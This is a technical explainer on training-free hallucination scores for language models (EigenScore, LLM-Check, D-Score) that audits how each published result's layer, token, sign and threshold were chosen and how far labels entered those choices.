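# Layer and token choices in training-free hallucination scores: where labels enter, and how to compare fairly with supervised probes

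## What a training-free score is and where labels can enter

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write fluent text that is false or that their source documents do not support. A detector can flag hallucinations by checking claims against an external source, by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing their wording, or by using the numbers the model computes while generating its answer. The last approach can require little extra computation because the model computes those numbers anyway, and several groups have found that they differ, on average, between right and wrong answers.

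Some of these internal detectors are classifiers, with weights fitted to answers that people have labelled as correct or hallucinated. Others, usually called "training-free", use a fixed formula to turn the model's internal values into a score. Labels cost money, and *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that relying on them limits how well a detector generalises to unseen data. But someone using a formula still has to choose which layer of the model to use, which words to include and whether a high score indicates hallucination. The natural way to choose is to try the options on answers whose correctness is already known, which uses labels even though no weights are trained.

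### What there is to measure inside a model

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. The vectors then pass through $L$ layers, each of which updates them. The vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$ is that token's hidden state, $h_t^{(\ell)}$. Llama-2-7B, which many of these papers use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a text of 100 tokens gives 3,200 hidden states to choose from.

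Tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and for a text of $m$ tokens each head produces an $m \times m$ table of weights called an attention map. Row $j$ holds the weights that token $j$ puts on each earlier token and, on the diagonal, on itself. The weights in each row sum to one, and entries above the diagonal are zero because a token cannot attend to later tokens.

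A researcher can collect all this by feeding a finished text through the model in one pass, which is called teacher forcing. The text can come from a different model. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) uses Llama-2-7B to score answers that GPT-4 wrote, because researchers can't access GPT-4's internals.

### Probes, labelled sets and AUROC

A supervised probe is a small classifier on top of a hidden state. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the plainest version,

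$$\hat p = \sigma\!\left(w^\top h_q^{(\ell)}\right),$$

where $q$ is a token position, $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights and the function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output $\hat p$ estimates the probability that the answer is a hallucination. Training finds the $w$ that best reproduces the labels. It does not find $\ell$ or $q$, which the researcher has to supply. The same paper works with two positions, one before the model has generated any of the answer and one at the second-last token of the finished sequence. Or one can decline to choose at the outset: *EnsemHalDet* (2026) trains a separate logistic regression for the hidden states of each layer and for each attention head, which in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer comes to 1,056 probes.

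The labels usually come from comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. A careful evaluation splits the labelled examples into a training set for fitting weights, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set used only for the final result. Settings are anything the formula leaves open, such as the layer or the token position.

That figure is most often the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half:

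$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{hall}} > s_{\text{corr}}) + \tfrac12 P(s_{\text{hall}} = s_{\text{corr}}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold, and multiplying every score by ten does not change it. A value well below 0.5 means the score separates the two groups, but in the opposite direction to the one the researcher assumed.

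### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, put the same question to a model $K$ times and measure how far the answers scatter. From each sampled answer they take one hidden state to stand for the whole answer (its embedding), and they set the $K$ vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$. The score is

$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac1K \log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I_K) = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \log\lambda_i, \qquad \Sigma = Z^\top J_d Z.$$

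Here $J_d$ centers each vector by subtracting the mean of its $d$ coordinates, $\Sigma$ is the resulting $K \times K$ covariance matrix, $\alpha$ is a small constant, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I_K$. If the answers' vectors scatter in many directions, many eigenvalues are large. A high EigenScore should mean that the sampled answers differ in meaning, which in turn should mean that the model is unsure and making its answer up.

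In one of the paper's examples, LLaMA-7B answered "the detroit red wings" in every sample when asked which team has won the most Stanley Cups. The correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Identical answers leave one large eigenvalue, 5.235, and nine that equal $\alpha = 0.001$. The mean of their base-10 logarithms is $(0.72 - 9 \times 3)/10 = -2.63$, the published value. A question on which the model repeated the correct answer, "electors", also scores −2.63, because the formula measures agreement between samples, whether or not the repeated answer is correct.

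$\alpha$ accounts for nine tenths of that calculation. Raising it to 0.01 changes the score for the same answers from −2.63 to −1.73. Because $\alpha$ raises small eigenvalues proportionally more than large ones, it can also change how two questions rank, and therefore the AUROC. An independent implementation, LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*, uses natural logarithms, which would turn −2.63 into −6.05. This change of base wouldn't affect rankings, but a threshold copied from the paper would no longer work.

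Chen and colleagues print eleven such cases, which is enough to work out an AUROC by hand. Four answers count as correct, with scores of −2.63, −2.40, −2.23 and −1.85. Seven count as hallucinations, with scores of −2.63, −1.69, −1.61, −1.59, −1.41, −1.40 and −1.05. Pairing each hallucination with each correct answer gives 28 pairs. Six of the hallucinations score above all four correct answers, which contributes 24 points. The seventh, the Red Wings answer, ties with one correct answer, which adds half a point, and scores below the other three. The AUROC is therefore 24.5 out of 28, or 0.875. These are display cases, so this figure is not an estimate of how well the score performs in general. On the full Natural Questions set, from which the cases come, the paper reports about 0.77 for this model.

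One of the seven answers labelled as hallucinations says that the body best absorbs iron in the small intestine. The reference answer is the duodenum, which is part of the small intestine. In the main experiments, an answer counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, exceeds 0.5. Raising that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increases EigenScore's AUROC on the question set CoQA from 0.764 to 0.835, with no change to the detector.

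The formula does not specify the layer, the token whose hidden state represents the answer, the number of samples $K$, the constant $\alpha$, or the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. In principle it also leaves the sign open, but here the argument about uncertainty determines the sign before anyone looks at data.

### Hidden Score and Attention Score

LLM-Check needs only one answer. Its Hidden Score takes the hidden states of all $m$ tokens at one layer as the columns of a $d \times m$ matrix $H_\ell$ and computes

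$$\text{Hidden Score}_\ell = \frac1m\log\det(H_\ell^\top H_\ell) = \frac2m\sum_{i=1}^m\log\sigma_i,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $H_\ell$ (their squares are the eigenvalues of $H_\ell^\top H_\ell$). The algebra is close to EigenScore's, but the vectors are now the tokens of one text where EigenScore has one vector for each of several answers. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the token vectors span. Two vectors of length one at right angles span a square of area 1 and score 0; at an angle of ten degrees they score −1.75. A high Hidden Score should mean that the token vectors spread out more, which Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, describe as a more diffuse representation and link to hallucination.

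The volume also depends on the lengths of the vectors. Doubling every vector adds $2\log 2$, about 1.39, to the score regardless of their directions, so a threshold that works at one layer need not work at another.

The Attention Score uses the attention maps. A matrix with zeros above its diagonal has a determinant equal to the product of its diagonal entries, so the log-determinant is just a sum of logarithms and needs no eigenvalue computation. Averaged over $m$ tokens and $n$ heads, as Yeats and colleagues write it,

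$$\text{Attention Score}_\ell = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log A^{(\ell,i)}_{jj},$$

with $A^{(\ell,i)}$ the map of head $i$ at layer $\ell$. A high Attention Score should mean that tokens put more weight on themselves and less on what came before, a pattern that these authors associate with hallucination on experimental grounds. Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate it with two versions of an article about a dinosaur documentary. Over the tokens of the false title, "The Song of Big Al", the mean log weight is −5.42. Over the true title, "The Ballad of Big Al", it is −5.85. Undo the logarithm and the typical self-weight is 0.44 per cent against 0.29 per cent. The gap is real in this pair, but small enough that one would want to see it on many texts before trusting it.

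Both formulas leave open the choice of layer and window, meaning which tokens count among the $m$. LLM-Check includes the prompt along with the response. The Attention Score also requires choosing which heads to use and how to combine them. The sign is much less secure for these scores than for EigenScore, because no argument for it is as direct as "uncertainty produces varied answers". When Yeats and colleagues built responses that repeat themselves with contradictory numbers, the Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.00 on multiplication questions. It separated the incoherent responses from the rest perfectly, but with the standard sign it ranked every incoherent response as sounder than all the others.

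### Five degrees of label use

Each blank in a formula gets filled somehow, and what matters for a reader is how much the filling drew on labels. It helps to distinguish five degrees:

1. A rule fixes the setting in advance. "Use the middle layer" is such a rule. *PARALLAX* (2026) takes hidden states at 60, 70, 80 and 85 per cent of a model's depth, which in Llama-3.3-70B means layers 48, 56, 64 and 68.
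2. Unlabelled data determine the setting. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) picks a layer from a peak in the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary.
3. The researcher tries the options on a labelled validation set and keeps the best.
4. The researcher tries the options on the test set and reports the best. A layer chosen this way is an oracle layer, since nobody could have known it beforehand.
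5. Training fits weights to labels.

The first two degrees are label-free selection rules. Such a rule may come from someone's earlier labelled experiments, which is fine as long as those experiments did not use the current test set. If they did, the rule belongs to the fourth degree.

The numbering reflects how directly labels shape the detector, not how fairly the detector is evaluated. A probe trained on one set and evaluated on an untouched test set gives a fair estimate of its own performance. Using an oracle layer makes the estimate for a fixed formula unfair, because the same test labels are used to choose the layer and to evaluate the formula.

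The degrees also apply to each setting of a method separately. A supervised probe's weights are at the fifth degree, but its layer and token position can be at any of the other four. LayerMix, a procedure from *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), uses labels at two degrees. It ranks all layers by cross-validated AUROC, measured on labelled examples held out from fitting (third degree), then fits a probe on each of the top five layers (fifth degree).

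Most of the EigenScore settings that Chen and colleagues report are at the first degree: the middle layer, the last token, ten samples, and $\alpha = 0.001$. An optional step clips extreme values, using limits taken from a store of 3,000 recent token embeddings. It needs no labels, so it is at the second degree. To turn the score into a yes-or-no alarm, they choose the threshold that best balances detections against false alarms (−1.74 in the cases above). This choice requires labels, so the threshold is at the third degree at best. It doesn't affect the AUROC, but it matters to anyone who wants to deploy the score.

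The Hidden Score and the Attention Score have no weights, so neither uses labels at the fifth degree. LLM-Check's published results are the best over all layers, which puts the choice of layer at the fourth degree. Computing the Attention Score at all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B takes only 0.22 seconds per example, which helps explain why people try every layer. The same formulas can be lower on the scale if someone takes layer 20 from the paper and applies it to a new dataset without trying other layers. For the new data, that layer is a rule fixed in advance.

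### "No training" and "no labels"

Scores are often described as both training-free and label-free, and Wang and colleagues claim both for theirs. Their score sums how far an answer's averaged hidden state moves from layer to layer and subtracts how much it turns. They subtract the turning because, when they compared correct and incorrect answers, the correct ones turned less. Labels therefore decided part of the formula, even though nothing was trained.

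The opposite combination exists too. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) trains without labels. Its method answers each question both "Yes" and "No" and searches for a direction among the hidden states along which the two versions come out as opposites. That is fitting in the full sense, with a loss function to minimise, and no one supplies the right answers. (A direction that reverses under negation still does so when read backwards, so the property leaves open which end stands for truth. The sign needs settling here as well.)

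A detector's mathematics doesn't show whether it is training-free. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) computes eigenvalues from attention maps, as a training-free score might, but feeds the largest ones to a trained probe.

Choosing a score's layer with labels involves much less supervision than training a probe. Picking one of 32 layers and one of two signs is a choice among 64 candidates, so the labels contribute at most six bits, the equivalent of six yes-or-no answers. A probe on one layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 weights to fit. In its comparison of methods, LLM-Check marks its scores as independent of training, which it defines as needing no fine-tuning or training of a model. That description is accurate, but it would be inaccurate to call the results in its tables label-free.

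## Listing the settings of a score and finding out how each was chosen

One method can use labels to several degrees at once, so the only way to find out how far a published result depends on them is to go through its settings one by one. An audit of this kind has three steps:

1. List everything the formula leaves open.
2. For each item, find the sentence, appendix or line of code that fixes it.
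3. Assign the item one of the five degrees of label use: a rule fixed in advance, unlabelled data, a labelled validation set, the test labels, or training.

If neither the paper nor the code shows how a value was chosen, the entry is "not stated". This is worth recording because the value could have been chosen by any method, including one that used the test labels.

### Making the list

Going through the formula symbol by symbol produces most of the list. A recent score with a short formula makes a good example. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, start from the same matrix as the Hidden Score, whose columns are the hidden states of a text's tokens at layer $j$. They then count the singular values that come within a factor $\tau$ of the largest one,

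$$D_\tau^{(j)} = \#\left\{\, i : \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i} \le \tau \right\},$$

and flag the text as a hallucination if the count exceeds a cut-off $\bar D$. Their reasoning is that when a text makes a claim that conflicts with what the model has learned, the hidden states carry traces of both the claim and the conflicting information, and so spread over more directions.

Three settings have symbols: the layer $j$, the tolerance $\tau$ and the cut-off $\bar D$. Settings without symbols include which tokens supply the columns, whether to center the matrix, whether a high or a low count indicates a hallucination, and which model reads the text. For a score that samples several answers, the number of samples and every sampling parameter are also settings.

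Constants like $\tau$ belong in the list because they can change how texts rank, and therefore the AUROC. Suppose that texts A and B both have a largest singular value of 100, that A's other values are 30, 6 and 5, and that B's are 15, 12 and 3. With $\tau = 10$, only values of at least 10 count, so A scores 2 and B scores 3. With $\tau = 20$, the floor drops to 5, so A scores 4 while B still scores 3.

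Listing the settings also reveals errors. In their introduction, Raimondi and colleagues reverse the inequality, writing $\sigma_1/\sigma_i > \tau$, which would count the weak directions and leave out the strong ones. Their formal definition and algorithm agree with the version above, so implementations should follow those.

### Where to look

Chen and colleagues put most of EigenScore's settings in one paragraph headed "Implementation Details". Besides the layer, token, $K$ and $\alpha$, they give the sampling temperature (0.5) and two parameters that limit which tokens the model can sample (top-p 0.99 and top-k 5). The paragraph doesn't include the layer used for the optional clipping of extreme values, which is given as the second-last layer in the method section and a figure caption. EigenScore with clipping therefore has two layer settings, one for clipping and one for reading the answer's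 embedding.

The LLM-Check paper lists its layers as row labels in the main results table ("LY 20", for example). Sriramanan and colleagues explain how they picked them in one sentence of an appendix on experimental details, not in the main text. Readers can find that appendix quickly through the checklist at the end of the paper, which is standard at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where it appeared. One item covers whether the paper specifies its hyperparameters and how the authors chose them, and the answer cites the appendix.

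Ablation figures show how a result changes as one setting varies. The caption usually names the model and dataset. If the same pair also appears in the main results, the authors have seen the test performance of every option, whether they chose the setting before or after running the ablation.

If a paper leaves a setting or how it was chosen unclear, the answer may be in the default arguments of the function that computes the score, the configuration files, or the evaluation script. A script that loops over layers and keeps the highest AUROC on the test set selects an oracle layer. Defaults can also affect later papers, because people who rerun a method as a baseline may keep them. LM-Polygraph's use of the natural logarithm in EigenScore is harmless, but a different default layer would not be.

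### The layer

EigenScore uses layer int($L/2$), half the number of layers rounded down. To support reading the last token at the middle layer, Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who trained classifiers on intermediate hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. The rule therefore draws on labelled experiments, but they used other data, so it remains at the first degree.

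However, Chen and colleagues also plot AUROC against the layer for LLaMA-7B on CoQA, where layers near the middle do best. This is one of the twelve pairs of model and dataset in their main results. They do not say whether the plot or the rule came first. If the plot came first, the middle layer is an oracle layer for that pair. The effect on the main results would still be limited, because they apply the same rule to all twelve pairs, and a plot for one pair could have tuned the rule only loosely to the other eleven.

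LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so int($L/2$) is 16, but the plot's caption gives the middle layer as 17. This is most likely because common software stores the input embeddings as an extra entry before layer 1, which makes the sixteenth layer the seventeenth entry. Someone who copies "layer 17" into code that counts differently will read a neighbouring layer, so an audit should record which numbering the paper uses.

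The fourth-degree entry for LLM-Check is based on the appendix sentence. The paper describes no separate validation set, and the best-performing layer changes from row to row. The table below lists the layers the paper names, all for FAVA-Annotation, a set of model-written passages in which people marked the errors and their types.

| Errors in the test set | Model computing the score | Layer, Hidden Score | Layer, Attention Score |
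|---|---|---|---|
| All types | Llama-2-7B | 20 | 21 |
| All types | Vicuna-7B | 15 | 19 |
| All types | Llama-3-8B | 15 | 23 |
| Wrong entity | not stated | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong relation | not stated | 21 | 21 |
| Invented | not stated | 20 | 20 |
| Subjective | not stated | 15 | 21 |
| Unverifiable | not stated | 20 | 5 |

Most of the layers lie between 15 and 23, so the choice looks fairly stable. The search was not confined to that range, though, since it selected layer 5 for unverifiable claims. A detector that switches to layer 5 for those claims couldn't be used in practice, because a user doesn't know in advance which type of error a text contains. The relation errors come from only 50 examples, few enough for chance to strongly affect which of 32 layers scores best.

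Sriramanan and colleagues don't name the layer they used for their other datasets. One of these is RAGTruth, in which people marked the unsupported parts of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. They score answers from five models on RAGTruth, and it isn't clear whether they used one layer for all five or chose one for each. For a set of single sentences from generated biographies, they remark that even early layers can be optimal, so those results may come from a layer far outside the range in the table.

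The best layer also depends on the measure. On FAVA-Annotation with Llama-2-7B, the Attention Score has its highest AUROC at layer 21. But if false alarms are allowed on 5 per cent of correct texts, it catches 23.35 per cent of hallucinations at layer 19 and only 14.97 per cent at layer 21. The main table uses layer 21 for every measure, so the authors evidently selected the layer by AUROC and kept it for the other measures. They deserve credit for this, since choosing the best layer for each measure would have raised the published figures further.

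The same appendix describes a better procedure, which recomputes the layer curves from 5, 20 and 50 pairs of texts, one with hallucinations and one without. The curves have the same general shape as the curve from the full dataset. The appendix suggests choosing a layer this way, and for a model like Llama-2-7B it recommends layers 19 to 23 for the Attention Score and about layer 20 for the Hidden Score. If someone picks the layer from 20 labelled pairs and tests on other examples, the layer is at the third degree. However, the full set has only 167 pairs and includes the smaller samples, so some agreement between the curves is automatic. The 50-pair sample alone is 30 per cent of the data. The figures in the main tables still come from the search over the full set.

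Raimondi and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of how they chose the D-Score's layer. In the method section, they write that validation data determine the layer, $\tau$ and $\bar D$. In the experiments, they write that they report results from the best-performing layer for each model, which they describe as standard in diagnostic work. They add that someone deploying the detector should instead fix the settings on a separate calibration set. When two passages conflict, the degree is based on the one that describes the printed numbers, which here is the passage in the experiments. Since they describe no validation split, the layer is at the fourth degree.

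Their baseline, the Hidden Score, has the same advantage. Its FAVA-Annotation results in their table equal LLM-Check's best-layer figures to the last digit. Although both scores use an oracle layer, the comparison may still be unfair because the D-Score has an extra setting, $\tau$. If the researchers tried ten values of $\tau$ at each of 32 layers, the D-Score's figure would be the best of 320 candidates and the Hidden Score's the best of 32. They don't say how many values they tried. The gap in AUROC on Llama-3-8B, 0.670 against 0.571, may well be larger than extra searching could produce, but the paper doesn't give enough information to check.

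A fourth group, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), did use validation data. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, they applied LLM-Check's scores to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Their dataset has 1,515 questions about RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols, with five answers to each. For each layer, they computed the score on a validation set and looked for the threshold that best separated hallucinated answers from the rest. They then applied the best-performing layer and its threshold to the test examples. For the Hidden Score, they say that the validation set had equal numbers of hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers.

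This is third-degree selection of both layer and threshold, and a sound way to evaluate a score. But their description of the detectors omits the size of the validation set, the layer chosen, and the measure used to choose it. They also credit the procedure to LLM-Check, whose paper describes no validation set. Perhaps they meant to credit only the scores, but a reader who relied on the citation would think LLM-Check's own results were validated this way.

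They obtained AUROCs close to chance, 0.459 ± 0.071 for the Attention Score and 0.501 ± 0.048 for what appears to be the Hidden Score. LLM-Check reported 0.723 for the Attention Score at its best layer. The whole difference can't be attributed to honest layer selection, because the questions, the model and the length of the texts also changed, and the sign may have changed too.

### The sign

In LLM-Check, Sriramanan and colleagues count a score at or above the threshold as hallucination, for both the Hidden Score and the Attention Score. Lu and colleagues interpret both scores the opposite way. In their appendix, they take a high Hidden Score as a mark of complete and reliable internal representations, and a low one as a possible hallucination. For the Attention Score, they associate weak self-attention with hallucination, whereas Sriramanan and colleagues associate it with truthful text.

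Even their own descriptions of the Hidden Score seem inconsistent. Their results table lists a score called "Spectral Entropy", which they credit to LLM-Check. The table comments that sparse spectral patterns imply factual coherence. A sparse spectrum has few large singular values, so it tends to give a low Hidden Score. The most natural reading of the comment is therefore that low scores indicate truth, which contradicts the appendix. The table's comment on the Attention Score does match the appendix.

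Reversing the sign of the Attention Score would change its AUROC from 0.459 to 0.541. Given the margin of 0.071, neither figure is clearly different from chance, so these data don't show which sign is right. The sign could have been chosen before testing by reversing the score if its AUROC on the validation set was below 0.5. That would have used labels at the third degree and added one line to the description.

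LLM-Check raises a similar question about perplexity, a score based on the probabilities that the model gives to the words of the text. Sriramanan and colleagues observe that negated perplexity helps to detect entity errors, while ordinary perplexity helps with relation errors. If negated perplexity has an AUROC above 0.5 for entity errors, ordinary perplexity must be below 0.5 for them, yet their table lists perplexity above 0.5 for both types (0.601 and 0.581). So either they changed the sign between the two rows, or their remark concerns only part of the ROC curve. They did not reverse every score that fell below chance, because the entropy of the next-token probabilities stays at 0.459 for entity errors and 0.441 for invented ones in the same table.

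The signs of the other two scores come from arguments about mechanism. EigenScore's sign follows from the argument that uncertainty makes answers vary, and the D-Score's from the argument about conflicting information. The D-Score argument is weaker because, as Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge, long or complex texts could also spread over many directions, but it still gives a reason for the sign that does not depend on the test labels.

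### Tokens, heads and samples

Chen and colleagues tested their choice of the last token against averaging over all tokens, and concluded that the last token carries more information about truthfulness. According to the figure's caption, however, they took the last token from the middle layer and the average from the final layer, so the layer changed along with the token. Since the same figure shows the final layers doing badly even with the last token, the layer could account for much of the difference. The earlier literature therefore supports their choice of token more than this ablation does.

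The choice of the number of samples, $K$, is more reassuring. The paper tests $K$ from 5 to 40 on LLaMA-7B with Natural Questions and concludes that 20 gives the best balance between performance and computation, but its main experiments use 10. Authors tuning $K$ to improve their results would hardly have ignored their own recommendation, so the first degree is a reasonable entry. The paper also finds that any temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 can work and that performance drops above 1. Its value of 0.5 is well inside this range.

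LLM-Check computes its scores over both the prompt and the response. For the biography sentences, Sriramanan and colleagues start with an introductory line naming the subject, then add the earlier sentences of the same passage before the sentence under test. Except near the start of a passage, most of the scored tokens therefore come from outside that sentence. The Attention Score averages over the heads at a layer, so no heads need to be selected. In the worked example with the two dinosaur titles, the paper describes the layer only as "an intermediate layer", so reproducing the example requires trying several layers.

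The D-Score's window is hard to find. Raimondi and colleagues define the score for an "input text". They mention that the D-Score evaluation used prompt–response pairs only when they describe a later experiment, in which they ask the models to judge the texts directly. Lu and colleagues compute the Hidden Score from a question–answer pair but do not specify whether the answer includes the chain of reasoning. In their data the chains average between roughly 1,000 and 1,400 tokens and the final answers between about 210 and 620, so the window is much longer if it includes the chain.

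### Constants and thresholds

Chen and colleagues include $\alpha$ in EigenScore to keep the covariance matrix from becoming singular. They set it to 0.001 without explaining the choice and report no test of other values. The first degree is the natural entry for a round number with a numerical purpose, but this assumes that they tried no other values.

The clipping step used by Chen and colleagues is hard to classify because its settings may fall at different degrees. The limits are at the second degree, since they are set from unlabelled data, at the top and bottom 0.2 per cent of each hidden unit's recent activations. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining these limits: from the current input alone, from a batch of inputs computed beforehand, and from a store that updates as the detector runs. The AUROCs were 0.781, 0.799 and 0.804 on CoQA, and 0.748, 0.753 and 0.765 on Natural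 Questions. They adopted the store, which had the highest AUROC on both datasets. Both datasets are also in the main results, so the decision to use a store may be at the fourth degree. The possible gain over the batch is small, 0.005 on CoQA and 0.012 on Natural Questions.

Raimondi and colleagues call $\tau$ in the D-Score user-defined and don't report the number they used, so there is no value to classify. They do provide a map of AUROC over layers and values of $\tau$ for Llama-3-8B on FAVA-Annotation, one of the model and dataset pairs in their results. They point to a broad region of the map where neighbouring combinations perform similarly. This supports the claim that the result doesn't depend on one lucky combination, but it can't show that someone without test labels would have chosen a combination in the good region.

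Many papers also report accuracy, which depends on a threshold. Chen and colleagues, for example, report accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They choose the threshold that maximises $\sqrt{\text{TPR}\times(1-\text{FPR})}$, where TPR is the share of hallucinations caught and FPR is the share of correct answers wrongly flagged. They do not mention using separate data to choose it.

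Sriramanan and colleagues do not explain how they chose their accuracy thresholds, but their results suggest that they may have used the test examples. On a balanced test set, the threshold with the highest accuracy must score at least 50 per cent, because flagging everything already achieves that. In their results by error type, every accuracy is above 50 per cent, even where the AUROC is below 0.5. On unverifiable claims, for instance, perplexity has an AUROC of 0.493 and an accuracy of 59.8 per cent. This pattern is what one would expect if they had chosen each threshold on the test examples, though it does not prove that they did. Raimondi and colleagues mention "selecting a threshold" for accuracy without naming the data, so they may have done the same.

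### One name, several settings

An audit covers one set of results, and its entries may not hold for another paper that uses the same method name, or even for another table in the same paper. In their main results on CoQA, Chen and colleagues use ten samples, judge correctness by word overlap, and report an EigenScore AUROC of 0.808 for LLaMA-7B. In an appendix, they follow another group's set-up with five samples and report 0.757. The same change lowers AUROC by only 0.006 for LLaMA-13B. For OPT-6.7B, they use ten samples in both places, and AUROC stays at 0.775.

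The sample count alone could explain that, but not the results that use a sentence-similarity model to determine correctness, where OPT-6.7B also drops, from 0.765 to 0.719. Something else must have changed, perhaps the similarity cut-off for a correct answer, but the appendix does not identify it.

The change is larger when Sriramanan and colleagues run EigenScore as a baseline. EigenScore was designed to measure a model's uncertainty from its hidden states on its own answers. They instead generated 20 additional responses to each FAVA-Annotation prompt with GPT-3 and computed the score from Llama-2-7B's hidden states. The labels also belong to a fixed passage that was not among the 20 responses. The AUROC of 0.590 is therefore a result for an adaptation of EigenScore. They don't name the layer used for EigenScore, and they mention taking the best layer only for their own two scores, so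 the baseline may not have had the same search.

The table below completes the audit. Its numbers show the degree of label use, from 1 (a rule fixed in advance) to 4 (the test labels). The two rows marked "reasoning models" describe the scores as Lu and colleagues applied them.

| Method | Layer | Tokens and heads | Sign for hallucination | Constants and sampling | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
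| EigenScore | Middle: 1 as presented, with an ablation on one test pair | Last token: 1 as presented | High, from an argument: 1 | $K=10$, $\alpha=0.001$, temperature 0.5: 1 as presented; clipping limits: 2 | Uses labels; data not stated |
| Hidden Score | Best for each result: 4 | Prompt and response: 1 as presented | High; how chosen not stated | None in the formula | Not stated |
| Attention Score | Best for each result: 4 | Prompt and response, mean over heads: 1 as presented | High; how chosen not stated | None in the formula | Not stated |
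| D-Score | Best for each model: 4 | Apparently prompt and response: 1 as presented | High, from an argument: 1 | Value of $\tau$ not stated | Data not stated |
| Hidden Score, reasoning models | Best on validation set: 3 | Question and answer; place of the reasoning not stated | Descriptions conflict | None in the formula | 3 |
| Attention Score, reasoning models | Best on validation set: 3 | Window not stated | Low, from an argument: 1 | None in the formula | 3 |

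## Measuring how much the layer matters

A layer curve plots AUROC at every layer, which shows how much a result depends on the choice of layer. An audit can't show this, even if it finds that researchers used test labels to pick the layer. If most layers give nearly the same AUROC, using test labels to pick the best one raises it only slightly. If only two of 32 layers work, someone who applies the score without test labels could get a far worse result than the published one.

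### Drawing the curve and reading it

Drawing a layer curve takes three steps:

1. Run each labelled text through the model once and store the score at all $L$ layers. This gives a table with one row per text and one column per layer.
2. Fix the sign and every other setting, then compute the AUROC $A_\ell$ of each column.
3. Draw a new sample of rows with replacement, as large as the original, and recompute the whole curve. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the values at each layer form its confidence interval. This procedure is called bootstrapping. If several answers belong to one question, draw questions and keep their answers together.

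For a supervised probe, the second step also involves training a separate probe at each layer and computing its AUROC on held-out texts. Resampling the test set doesn't capture variation from training, so the training should be repeated with different random seeds and splits.

The intervals are wide on small datasets. For a score near chance, with $n_1$ hallucinated and $n_0$ correct answers, the standard error of the AUROC is about

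$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}.$$

With equal numbers of hallucinated and non-hallucinated texts, the 95 per cent interval for an AUROC is about ±0.11 for 100 texts, ±0.06 for 334 and ±0.01 for 8,000. Two layers can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap, because their scores come from the same texts and tend to rise and fall together. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.03^2 \times (1-0.9)} \approx 0.013$. Resampling the texts and computing every layer's AUROC on each resample gives an interval for this difference directly.

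Three properties of the curve matter most. The first is the gap in AUROC between the oracle layer and the chosen layer $c$, $\max_\ell A_\ell - A_c$. This gap tends to be slightly too large because the highest of many noisy values is usually an overestimate. The second is the width of the plateau, the number of consecutive layers around the best one whose AUROC is within some tolerance of the maximum, such as 0.02. The third is whether the curve crosses 0.5, which would mean the score's sign reverses between layers.

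Suppose a six-layer model gives AUROCs of 0.43, 0.52, 0.66, 0.67, 0.65 and 0.58. The gap between the best layer and the final layer is 0.09. The plateau is three layers wide, because layers 3 to 5 are within 0.02 of the best. The AUROC crosses 0.5 between layers 1 and 2, so if the confidence interval at layer 1 excludes 0.5, a high score points towards correct answers at that layer and towards hallucinations at all the others. Some evaluation code replaces any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, which would turn 0.43 into 0.57 and hide the reversal.

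### Curves for training-free scores

Chen and colleagues plotted EigenScore's performance by layer for LLaMA-7B on CoQA, and shallow and final layers do much worse than layers near the middle. Their main results give an AUROC of 0.804 at the middle layer when a sentence-similarity model is used to label answers as correct or incorrect, as it is for this curve. With 7,983 questions, the interval at each layer is only about ±0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain a large drop at both ends. However, the curve covers only one model and one dataset.

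*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* provides a broader test of the middle-layer rule. The researchers measured the gap to the oracle layer for three methods:

- EigenScore at the middle layer.
- Local intrinsic dimension (LID), a score that estimates the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states around a given answer. They read it one layer after the layer where it is highest.
- Supervised probes at a layer chosen from unlabelled data.

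They show the gaps in a bar chart, averaged over datasets and then over two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They describe the gaps as relatively large for EigenScore and LID and substantially smaller for probes. In their tables, EigenScore at the middle layer averages an AUROC of 0.550 for Llama and 0.714 for Mistral over five question-answering datasets. LID averages 0.530 and 0.558. EigenScore's weak result on Llama is therefore partly due to a poor choice of layer.

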